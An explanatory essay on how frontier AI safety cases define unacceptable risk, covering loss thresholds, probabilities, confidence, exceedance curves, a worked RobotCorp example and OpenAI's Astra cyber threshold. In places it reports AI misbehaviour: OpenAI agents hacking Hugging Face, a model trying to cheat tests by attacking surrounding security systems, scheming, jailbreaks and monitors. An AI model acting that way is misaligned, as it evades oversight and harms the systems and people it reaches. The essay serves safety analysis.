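# Defining Unacceptable Risk from AI Systems: Probabilities, Losses and Agreed Terms in Safety Claims

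## What the claim "does not pose unacceptable risk" leaves undefined

A safety case is a document in which a developer argues, step by step and from evidence, that people can use a system safely enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation have written safety cases for decades, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to write them too. Every safety case supports one main claim, called the top-level claim. Goemans and colleagues published a template for safety cases about cyber misuse (using an AI system to carry out cyberattacks). *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) quotes the template's top-level claim as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

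Before anyone can judge that sentence true or false, they need to know several things that are not in it:

- Which loss counts. Stolen money, leaked medical records and deaths in a hospital without power can all follow from a cyberattack, and they do not share a unit.
- How large the loss has to be. Fraud against one small firm and the collapse of a national payment system are both cyber harms.
- How probable a loss of that size may be before the risk becomes unacceptable.
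- Over what period. A probability per year and a probability over the whole life of a model are different numbers.
- Which configuration of the system the claim covers: the bare model, or the model with its safeguards, its tools and any later training. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a case with a margin for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Past that margin the developer must write a new case.
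- In which setting people will use it. In the same sketch anyone with a free online account can reach the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. A release to fifty vetted laboratories would need a different argument.
- Compared with what. The claim could concern all the cyber risk that involves the system, or only the part that the system adds to what attackers can already do.

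The template partly defines the top-level claim by splitting it into two sub-claims: that the system would give attackers no uplift (no added ability) with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. "Uplift" implies a comparison, and the rest of the wording partly describes the configuration and setting. Neither sub-claim specifies a kind of loss, a size, a probability or a period. Read literally, they need none, because a system that adds nothing to any attack passes every possible limit. But Barrett and colleagues point out that developers cannot make such claims unequivocally in practice. An evaluator who finds that a model saves a skilled attacker one afternoon needs the missing terms to decide whether that matters.

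### Risk, loss, severity and probability

A house beside a river can illustrate the basic terms. The loss is the harm that occurs, here the damage from a flood. Severity is the size of the loss, say £20,000 in repairs. Probability is how likely a loss of that size is over a stated period, say one in fifty in any year. Risk combines severity and probability, often by multiplying them, which gives £400 a year for this house.

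Multiplying probability by loss hides how large the loss could be. A bad gutter that costs the owner £400 every year has the same expected cost as the flood, but an owner with £5,000 in the bank can afford the gutter and not the flood. A risk threshold therefore states probability and loss separately, as the highest tolerable probability of a loss of a given size over a given period. The owner might accept at most a one in a hundred chance, in any year, of repairs above £10,000. The probability that the loss in a period is larger than a stated amount is called the exceedance probability.

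The probability of a loss depends heavily on the period it covers. If each year is independent of the last, a 2 percent chance per year becomes about 45 percent over a thirty-year mortgage. Two surveyors who agree about a house could therefore report 2 percent and 45 percent, if one gives the risk per year and the other gives it for the whole mortgage.

Configuration and comparison also have counterparts in the house example. If the owner fits a flood door, the risk that remains is the residual risk. If she lays a patio that sends rainwater towards the cellar, the patio's marginal risk is the risk it adds compared with the house as it stood. A patio can add little risk to a house that already floods every spring, but the overall risk of flood damage is still high.

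In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues fill in the same blanks for an AI system. They set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths, but they offer the sketch as an illustration and do not call it sound.

### Safety cases and their parts

The vagueness of "unacceptable" predates the cyber template. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. Buhl and colleagues write "safe enough", which they say in a footnote means the same as "does not pose unacceptable risk". Both definitions of a safety case rely on an undefined term, so anyone writing a safety case has to define it.

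The definition was written that way in response to an earlier approach. Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following set rules of product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases put the burden on the developer to argue that an outcome, sufficient safety, had been reached, and the reviewer started from the assumption that the system was unsafe. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to build or license a system. Someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides.

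Many AI safety cases use a scheme of claims, arguments and evidence, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is true or false, for instance that a model cannot break into a bank's network. Evidence is a trusted fact or result, such as the model's scores on a set of hacking tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, in this case why failure on those tests shows that the model would fail against a real bank. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any of these parts. For example, the testers may have prompted the model badly or given it fewer tools than a criminal would have. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

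The cyber template rests on an inability argument, which holds that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. If a system has that ability, its developer must argue either that controls would stop it or that it can be trusted to refrain. Such a case is harder to write, and the prospect of more capable models drew AI institutes to safety cases. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were sufficient, but that much more capable models might need other kinds of argument. AISI also liked that safety cases let developers with different technical approaches each argue for their own. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included versions of safety cases in their policies for high-capability models.

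Those policies are safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's general plan for all its frontier models, while a safety case concerns one system. A developer can show that a model stays below every limit in the company's framework and still not have a safety case, because, according to Buhl and colleagues, the case must also explain why a model below those limits is safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective. They note that practitioners mostly view them favourably, but that a standing criticism is that they can give false assurance. AI also makes safety cases harder to manage. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification and can then hold it fixed, whereas Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a model's capabilities after training, and that a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of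 the people who built a product on it. After such an update, a claim about "the AI system" may no longer describe the system in use.

Older industries also have standards that set how much rigour a given level of risk requires, such as ISO 26262 for electronic systems in vehicles. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for frontier AI, so each developer had to work out alone how much assurance was enough.

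### Practice in late 2026

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should support a clear conclusion, "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying a system, but it presented only sketches of such cases.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, two months after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now believed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for how it performs tasks). This is a little weaker than demanding safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", though it wrote that the documentation would ideally rise to that level.

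The procedure is fairly detailed. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a second member of staff writes a dissenting report with an independent risk assessment, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI also recommends "blocking thresholds" tied to whether models recognise that they are being tested.

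OpenAI's opening statement does not specify a tolerable risk, either as a loss or as a probability, and neither of the two news accounts reports one. Leaders with a veto can stop the run, but each has to set their own threshold for doing so. Two of them could agree on every fact in a safety case and still disagree about whether to stop the run, without either being mistaken.

Later announcements have the same gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among the processes the company has already introduced. A model needs one safety review to move from research to use by employees and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient". On 16 November, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research,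 will examine four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first is "Training did not incentivize subversion", and none of the four includes a probability. By 1 December, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders were proposing that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set limit on capability, but "adequate" is undefined too.

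OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) does specify a size of loss. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A reader still needs the probability and the time period. A shared standard could eventually supply both. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

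### A probability in a claim, and confidence in the claim

If OpenAI published a figure for how likely a loss is, there would still be a second number to consider, which is how confident someone should be in that claim given the argument and the evidence. People easily confuse this confidence with the probability of the loss.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference between a claim and confidence in that claim with a weather forecaster who expects sun all day tomorrow. In past records, one in twenty such forecasts was wrong. If that rate holds, she can add that she is 95 percent confident in her forecast. The 95 percent describes her method and reasoning and is not part of the forecast itself.

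The forecast in this analogy has no number, so the point is clearer if the forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of sun. A listener then knows the stated probability, but needs her record over many days to judge how far to trust her figures. One wet afternoon would not settle how likely sun was or how reliable she is. Developers of frontier AI are in a worse position than the forecaster, because nobody has a long record of catastrophe forecasts for frontier models to check them against.

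The two numbers interact. Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of both, *P*<sub>dss</sub> = *f*(*P*<sub>c</sub>, *P*<sub>conf</sub>), where *P*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of safety in the claim and *P*<sub>conf</sub> is confidence in the argument for it. They leave the function open, but a made-up case shows why it matters. A developer claims that the probability of a catastrophic loss is one in a million per year. A reviewer is 95 percent confident in the argument, and thinks that if the argument is wrong the true figure is one in a thousand. Her overall probability of the loss is

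0.95 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 51 in a million,

about fifty times the figure in the claim. Nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent of doubt. The developer could change the claim to one in a billion and her answer would barely move.

A developer can claim that the system poses no cyber risk at all, but few people will have much confidence in such a strong claim. She may find it easier to defend a weaker claim that allows a small stated probability of a loss above a stated size. Barrett and colleagues use an assurance method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, and cite their advice that a developer who wants to establish a probability for the system should state it in the claim and build the argument to justify it. A separate confidence figure expresses how sure someone is that the claim is true. The confidence needed depends on criticality, which is how serious the consequences of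 a failure would be, given who is exposed and whether anyone could control the failure.

### Four positions

People who work on such claims disagree about how to handle the undefined terms. Some want developers to state a loss, a probability and a period, and then defend the figures. Sceptics reply that nobody can know the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe well enough to base a decision on it. Others want developers to rely on capability thresholds (levels of ability in a model that trigger safeguards or a halt) or on comparisons with existing tools and earlier models. Still others want to settle the vocabulary first, perhaps with an ontology (an explicit list of the kinds of things a field talks about, with definitions and the relations between them), since, as Lee and colleagues observe, what one team calls a "robustness claim" may be something quite different to another.

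## The case for stating a probability, a loss and a period

Advocates of numbers want developers to replace "does not pose unacceptable risk" with a sentence of this form: for system S in setting E, the probability that the loss during period T exceeds a stated amount is at most *p*. In symbols,

*P*(*L*<sub>T</sub> > ℓ | S, E) ≤ *p*,

where *L*<sub>T</sub> is the loss that the system causes during the period and ℓ is the stated amount. The left-hand side is an exceedance probability.

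Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define a safety case in nearly these terms. The developer has to estimate that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a "deployment window" is below a threshold, for example 0.1 percent, and specify what the systems are, where they will operate and how much devastation counts as a catastrophe. A year later, Barrett and colleagues suggested rewriting the top-level claim of the cyber template to state that cyber misuse has at most a Z percent chance of causing the loss of more than $X billion or Y lives. This claim doesn't specify a time period, so a developer could fill in X, Y and Z and still mean anything from a week to the whole life of the model.

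### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Clymer and colleagues count every running copy of a model as part of the system, along with the surrounding software and the people who review flagged outputs, because the system's safety depends on all of them. A developer might state a probability of one in a million for a single copy and then run a million copies. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of them causes the harm is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. Clymer and colleagues call this calculation naive, partly because a developer who caught one copy misbehaving would do something about the others. Still, a reader who does not know whether a figure is for one copy or for all copies together could misjudge the risk by a factor of several hundred thousand.

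If a safety claim leaves out the setting, people can apply it where it does not hold. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own) in any deployment inside Google. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse that case for a Google customer and could not, because the argument relied on oversight at Google that a company buying the model does not get.

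If a safety claim doesn't state a loss, a reader can't tell whether a $200 fraud would violate it. The developer also needs a rule for deciding which losses the system caused. Clymer and colleagues attribute a catastrophe to AI systems if it would have been unlikely without their direct involvement. Without a rule like this, a developer can respond to almost any loss from a cyberattack by saying that the attackers would have succeeded without the system.

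Some engineering figures give the chance of failure per use instead of per year. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, give "pfd < 10<sup>−4</sup>" as an example of a claim that includes a probability. The letters stand for probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety device fails when it is needed. A plant that needs the device once a year has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that year, but if it needs the device fifty times, the chance could be as high as 1 in 200.

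A claim that gives a loss and a period but no probability rules the loss out entirely. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues wrote a fragment of a hypothetical safety case in which the developer claims that a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack will not cause more than $1bn of harm over seven days, the longest the developer should need to detect the attack and take the model offline. The developer supports this by pointing out that no earlier attack of a new kind had cost so much in the week after its detection. That history is evidence that such a loss is improbable, but it cannot show that the loss will not happen. Including a probability would let the developer limit the claim to what the history supports.

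### What the numbers are for

One argument for stating numbers is that they make a claim falsifiable. Suppose a company says only that its coding tool poses no unacceptable risk, and a fault in the tool's code then costs a customer $12m. The company can reply that a risk of that size was acceptable all along. If it had set the limit at $10m beforehand, everyone could see that the loss exceeded it.

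The probability is harder to falsify than the loss, because an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance does sometimes happen. But the event would change what a reasonable person believes. Take a reviewer who is 95 percent confident that the probability of harm per quarter is 1 in 10,000, and who thinks it is 1 in 100 if the company is wrong. After one harmful accident in the first quarter, her confidence in the company's figure should fall to about 16 percent:

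(0.95 × 1/10,000) / (0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100) ≈ 0.16.

After a quarter with no accident, confidence in the claim should rise only from 95 percent to 95.05 percent, whereas an accident should reduce it sharply. This falls short of what people usually mean by a testable prediction, but a wholly undefined claim does not allow even this calculation. Whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities is a separate dispute.

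Numbers also let a company divide a target among hazards, which it can't do with a word like "acceptable". If the whole system may cause unacceptable harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the company can give part of that probability to the team that works on misuse and the rest to the team that works on software faults, so each team knows what it has to show.

Barrett and colleagues' most developed argument is that a developer can support a weaker, numerical claim better than a claim of no risk. Part of the reason is that doubts add up. Bloomfield and Rushby's method is a simple way to calculate confidence in an argument by adding the doubts about its parts. Barrett and colleagues applied it to a small fragment with seven parts. To be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3 percent confident in every part, since seven doubts of 0.7 percent come to roughly 5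 percent. A full safety case has many more parts, and each one adds some doubt, so a more thorough case gets a lower confidence score under this method.

When a claim includes the probability of harm, a developer can improve that figure through extra engineering. If she adds a second, different safeguard, the probability should go down, and she can argue for the lower figure using what is known about that kind of safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby advise putting the probability in the claim for this reason. The advice seems good, but doubts outside the claim remain, because someone still has to judge whether the new argument is sound. Barrett and colleagues proposed comparing the two approaches as future work.

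### A worked example: RobotCorp

In their 2026 paper, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues invent a company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people in car factories and biology labs. Its chief executive wants an AI coding agent (a system that carries out programming tasks with little supervision) running on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The paper's top-level claim is that the probability of this agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000.

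Nobody has shown that the claim is true, even within the fiction. The team first meant to decide whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent. They could not make the case for deployment, so they considered instead whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. The 1 in 10,000 figure is therefore a target for later work.

The team defined "unacceptable harm" because the term would otherwise be as vague here as in the cyber template. For RobotCorp, it means a loss of more than $10m, any death, or more than one casualty. The $10m figure comes from the company's existing safety requirements. Replacing a vague term with a measurable one is called concretion in the method the team used. Bloomfield and Rushby list it as one of only five kinds of step that an argument may contain.

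The definition is specific enough for people to dispute how it classifies particular cases. Under it, one injured worker and $2m of damage is acceptable harm, as is a loss of $9.9m, but two injured workers with no damage is not. It is still somewhat vague, since a reader has to decide whether a bruised hand makes someone a casualty.

The team also defines the agent itself by the version of the model, the software that runs the model as an agent, and the list of things it has permission to do. The claim covers every configuration that RobotCorp uses during the three months. If the company changes any of these three elements, the agent can only propose code, not add it to the product, until the company has repeated its checks.

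Barrett and colleagues then divide the 1 in 10,000 among the sources of harm:

| Source of harm | Highest probability over three months | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1 in 10,000 | RobotCorp's safety case |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate case on misuse |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Split into mistakes and scheming |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another separate case |
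| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Split by how the harm reaches people |
| Scheming, through the robots' software | 1 in 40,000 | Worked out in most detail |
| Scheming, through RobotCorp's own systems | No figure | Outlined only |

Malice (1/20,000), mistakes (1/40,000) and scheming (1/40,000) add up to 1/10,000. Malice and mistakes make up three-quarters of that total, and the team left them to safety cases outside the project.

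### Why the parts can be added

It may look as if adding these probabilities assumes that malice, mistakes and scheming have nothing to do with each other. It does not. For any two events A and B,

*P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B).

The last term cannot be negative, so the probability that at least one of the events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. Suppose that harm from malice and harm without malice each have a probability of 1 in 20,000. The probability of at least one then stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000, however the two are related. It is 1 in 10,000 if they never occur in the same quarter, lower than that by 1 in 400 million if they are independent, and 1 in 20,000 if they always occur together.

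The method of adding up doubts relies on the same bound. Its lower limit for confidence holds without assuming independence, though Barrett and colleagues mistakenly listed independence among the method's assumptions in 2025.

The addition does require the branches to cover every harmful scenario. The RobotCorp team wrote a rule that assigns each scenario to exactly one branch, using the dominant cause when there are several. They noted that nobody had tested the rule on mixed cases. For an upper limit, "exactly one" is stricter than necessary. If an angry employee asks for a dangerous change and the agent then makes it worse by mistake, two teams could both count the scenario, and the sum would only be higher than it needs to be. But if each team leaves the scenario to the other, it goes uncounted and the sum may be too low. That could easily happen at RobotCorp, where different people would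 write the separate cases on malice and mistakes.

Losses that add up across branches need more care than single events. Suppose malice costs RobotCorp $6m and mistakes cost it another $6m. Neither branch exceeds $10m, but the company has lost $12m. The team's rule covers this only if the $12m is treated as one scenario, which two separate safety cases would probably not do. It is safer to divide the loss as well as the probability. If two branches together lose more than $10m, at least one has lost more than $5m, so the probability of a loss above $5m in each branch should stay within that branch's share. Similarly, one casualty in each branch makes two in total, so the limit for each branch would have to be zero.

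Safeguards that stand one behind the other call for multiplication, and there the relation between them does matter. In the branch for robot software, RobotCorp plans checks that catch harmful code before it joins the product, and physical limits on the robot in case some gets through. The team writes E for the share of deliberately planted faults that the checks must catch. They intend to derive it from the branch's 1 in 40,000, but have not yet done so. With invented figures the derivation could go as follows. The agent has a 1 in 100 chance of writing harmful code in a quarter, and the physical limits fail to stop one in ten of the faults that reach them. If the checks miss a share *m*, then

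1/100 × *m* × 1/10 ≤ 1/40,000,

which gives *m* ≤ 1/40. E must be at least 97.5 percent. The top-level target has become something that engineers can test. But the one in ten has to be the failure rate for faults that have already passed the checks. If the faults that are hardest to find are also the hardest for the physical limits to stop, an average taken over all faults will make the robot look safer than it is.

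### From three months to a year

If RobotCorp renews the claim every quarter and only just meets it each time, the probability over a year is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4 in 10,000. Even if the quarters are not independent, the union bound limits the probability to at most 4 in 10,000 over a year and 1 percent over twenty-five years.

The yearly figure is 4,000 times as high as the one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, but the harm could be a single death rather than the 1,000 deaths in the sketch.

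Limiting one company's risk does not limit the combined risk from all companies. If 2,500 companies like RobotCorp each ran a 4 in 10,000 risk of causing unacceptable harm every year, an average of one company a year would cause such harm, and all 2,500 claims could still be true.

### Faults in the example

Barrett and colleagues list the 1 in 10,000 target among their own open doubts because they did not derive it. They also did not assess how confident anyone should be in it. All the smaller limits have the same problem, since the team got them by halving the target and then halving it again. Equal halves are convenient, but a company would normally give a larger share of the total to the hazard that is hardest to reduce. Arithmetic can be used to check whether the smaller limits fit the total, but setting the total requires a decision about how much risk people should bear.

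The periods do not match either. The claim is about three months, but the definition counts harm over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code, and a robot sold this spring may run for ten years. The claim could cover only harm that happens within the three months. In that case, if the robot crushes someone in its sixth year because of code from this spring, no quarterly claim covers the death. The claim could instead cover all the harm that this quarter's code ever causes. Then each year in which the agent writes code can add as much as 4 in 10,000 to the probability of unacceptable harm at some point in the future, and after ten years the total could reach 4 in 1,000.

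The team saw part of this problem, pointing out that suspending the agent does nothing about code in robots that customers already own, but they leave the rest to the residual risk analysis. The claim would be clearer with two periods, one for when the agent writes the code and another for when the harm occurs. It could cover code written in the next three months and any harm within ten years of sale.

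The mistake with the plainest arithmetic is in the scheming branch, which may use 1 in 40,000 in total. The team divides it into harm through the robots' software and harm through RobotCorp's own systems, such as its finance software, and remarks that the shares are not set yet. But the claim for robot software already has a limit of 1 in 40,000, which is everything the branch has. Any probability at all for the other pathway could take the branch over its limit. If that pathway also had 1 in 40,000, the limits for the whole system would add up to

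1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/8,000,

a quarter more than the top-level claim allows. Giving each pathway 1 in 80,000 would fix it.

The pathway without a number is only required to have its risk "controlled to an acceptable residual risk". The team removed the undefined word "acceptable" from the top of the case but used it again three levels down.

These are faults in a draft, and the team describes it as one. Readers can find most of them with simple arithmetic, which is a reason to state the numbers. If the case had used only the word "acceptable", the pathway through RobotCorp's own systems would not have stood out.

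### Why one limit is not enough

Even if a company corrected all of this, very different systems could still satisfy the same claim. Suppose one agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $11m over three months and otherwise loses nothing. A second has the same chance of losing $10bn. Both meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 for losses above $10m. The expected loss, which is the average of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities, is $1,100 for the first agent and $1m for the second.

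The limit also doesn't cover losses below $10m. An agent that is certain to lose $9m every quarter never breaks it, though its expected quarterly loss is $9m. Any death counts as unacceptable harm at RobotCorp, so the same limit applies to an accident that kills one worker and an accident that kills two hundred.

One response is to limit the expected loss, which also limits the probability of large losses. If the expected loss per quarter is at most $1,000, the probability of losing $10m or more cannot be above 1 in 10,000, because those losses alone would bring the average above $1,000. But the same rule would treat a one in ten million chance of losing $10bn as no worse than losing $1,000 for certain, because the expected loss is the same, as it was for the flood and the gutter.

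An exceedance curve keeps them apart. It gives, for every size of loss, the probability that the loss over the period will be larger than that. The curve can only stay level or fall as the loss grows, since any loss above $100m is also above $10m. RobotCorp's claim fixes a limit at one point of the curve and leaves the rest free. A fuller claim would set limits at several points and require the system to meet all of them. These figures are invented:

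| Loss over three months | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| More than $1m | 1 in 1,000 |
| More than $10m | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than $100m | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than $1bn | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The agent that might lose $11m meets all four limits. The agent that might lose $10bn has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing more than $1bn, a hundred times the limit in the last row. The agent that always loses $9m exceeds the limit in the first row.

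The extra rows also limit the expected loss. Suppose no loss can exceed $10bn. With only the $10m limit, losses above $10m could contribute as much as $1m a quarter to the expected loss, as the $10bn agent shows. With the rows for $100m and $1bn as well, the worst combination the table permits is a 9 in 100,000 chance of losing $100m, a 9 in a million chance of losing $1bn and a 1 in a million chance of losing $10bn. These contribute $9,000, $9,000 and $10,000, or $28,000 in all.

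In this table, a loss ten times as large has to be ten times less probable. A regulator might want the limits to fall faster for the largest losses, and could still state them in the same form. Deaths would need their own curve, unless someone is willing to assign them a monetary value. Buhl and colleagues' limit for 1,000 or more deaths is one point on such a curve.

Older industries do something similar with less arithmetic. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes and cite the risk matrix of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel. The matrix has five levels of severity and five of probability, and marks which combinations are unacceptable. It is a rough exceedance curve that uses words such as "remote" and "hazardous" in place of most of the numbers, so its users still need a concrete definition of each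 word. For AI, Clymer and colleagues would extend the severity scale from "10 - 100 lives lost" to the total disempowerment of humanity, with a much lower probability limit at the most severe end.

A company has to argue for each point on the curve separately, and if it divides its target among hazards, it has to do so again at every point. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues recommended showing decision-makers the whole distribution of possible losses, because its shape contains more information than a single figure such as a 10 percent risk. They drew an illustrative distribution for cyber misuse, but acknowledged that their own analysis could not have produced a real one.

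## The case for capability thresholds and comparative risk

Most frontier developers base their decisions on whether a model reaches capability thresholds, rather than on a stated probability of loss. Many also compare the model with other systems. Both methods let a company act without the distribution of losses that Barrett and colleagues could not produce.

### From Seoul to the company frameworks

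At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to defining thresholds above which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "intolerable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the commitments let a company base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model.

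*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an intolerable risk to arms control, where treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines outright. The Seoul wording is weaker than a ban, because a company may still release a model above the threshold if it considers its safeguards adequate.

By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, and all three had chosen capability thresholds. Their thresholds, and those Meta published later, differ in form:

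- OpenAI has two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.
- Anthropic has thresholds for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.
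- Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.
- Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes. Its highest threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to bring one about.

### Why companies test capabilities

The strongest argument for capability thresholds is about what a developer can find out before release. Suppose a company wants to know how many extra successful cyberattacks a new model will cause in a year. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

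extra attacks = *N* × *a* × *u* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of groups that try to use the model for an attack, *a* is the share of them that get past its safeguards, *u* is the rise in the share able to build a working attack with its help, and *d* is the share of working attacks that defenders fail to stop.

The company can measure *u* by giving the same task to people with and without the model, and it can estimate *a* by paying testers to attack the safeguards. But *N* and *d* depend on criminals and on the security of other organisations. If *N* is between 20 and 200, and *d* is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, even if the company knows *a* and *u* exactly. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society.

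A capability threshold depends mainly on *u*, which a company can test while it can still change or withhold the model. Some regulators use a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer can work out that number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Koessler and colleagues would use computation only to pick out models that need a closer look.

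A threshold that leaves out *N* and *d* does not change when they do. If twice as many groups start using AI for attacks, the risk doubles but the model's test results stay the same. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that was, which can also make a threshold too strict if attackers cannot get hold of the model. A company that sets its cyber and biology thresholds separately may accept far more risk in one than in the other without knowing it.

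Measuring *u* can also be hard. If 5 percent of people can complete a task without the model and 6 percent can with it, a company would need about 8,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Most companies rely on automated tests and small expert exercises instead. The results depend on how the testers set the model up, because a frontier system's capabilities vary with its prompts and tools (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

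### One threshold, from scenario to safeguard

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity shows how the parts of a threshold fit together. The company first applied it in 2026, to a model called Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways such a model could cause severe harm. Malicious people could use it to attack well-defended systems, or the model could attack them itself, without authorisation or a malicious user.

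A model reaches the Critical capability level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) of every severity level, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

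Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It wrote one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

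These results are close to the first condition, but someone still had to judge that success against a browser and an operating system counted as success against "many" critical systems.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that flag suspected misuse) and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. To prevent unauthorised action, OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its instructions and added monitors that can stop it. It also gave each model very hard hacking tasks in which it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra did not try in any.

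### A decision without a probability

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded this the night before, based on several days of tests and the views of experts. OpenAI then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent.

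"Cannot rule out" is a cautious trigger because uncertainty about a model counts in favour of safeguards. OpenAI acted before it had shown that Astra met either condition. This caution made development slower and more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company had also stopped some training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

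In a post on 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It did not give a probability of severe harm for either decision.

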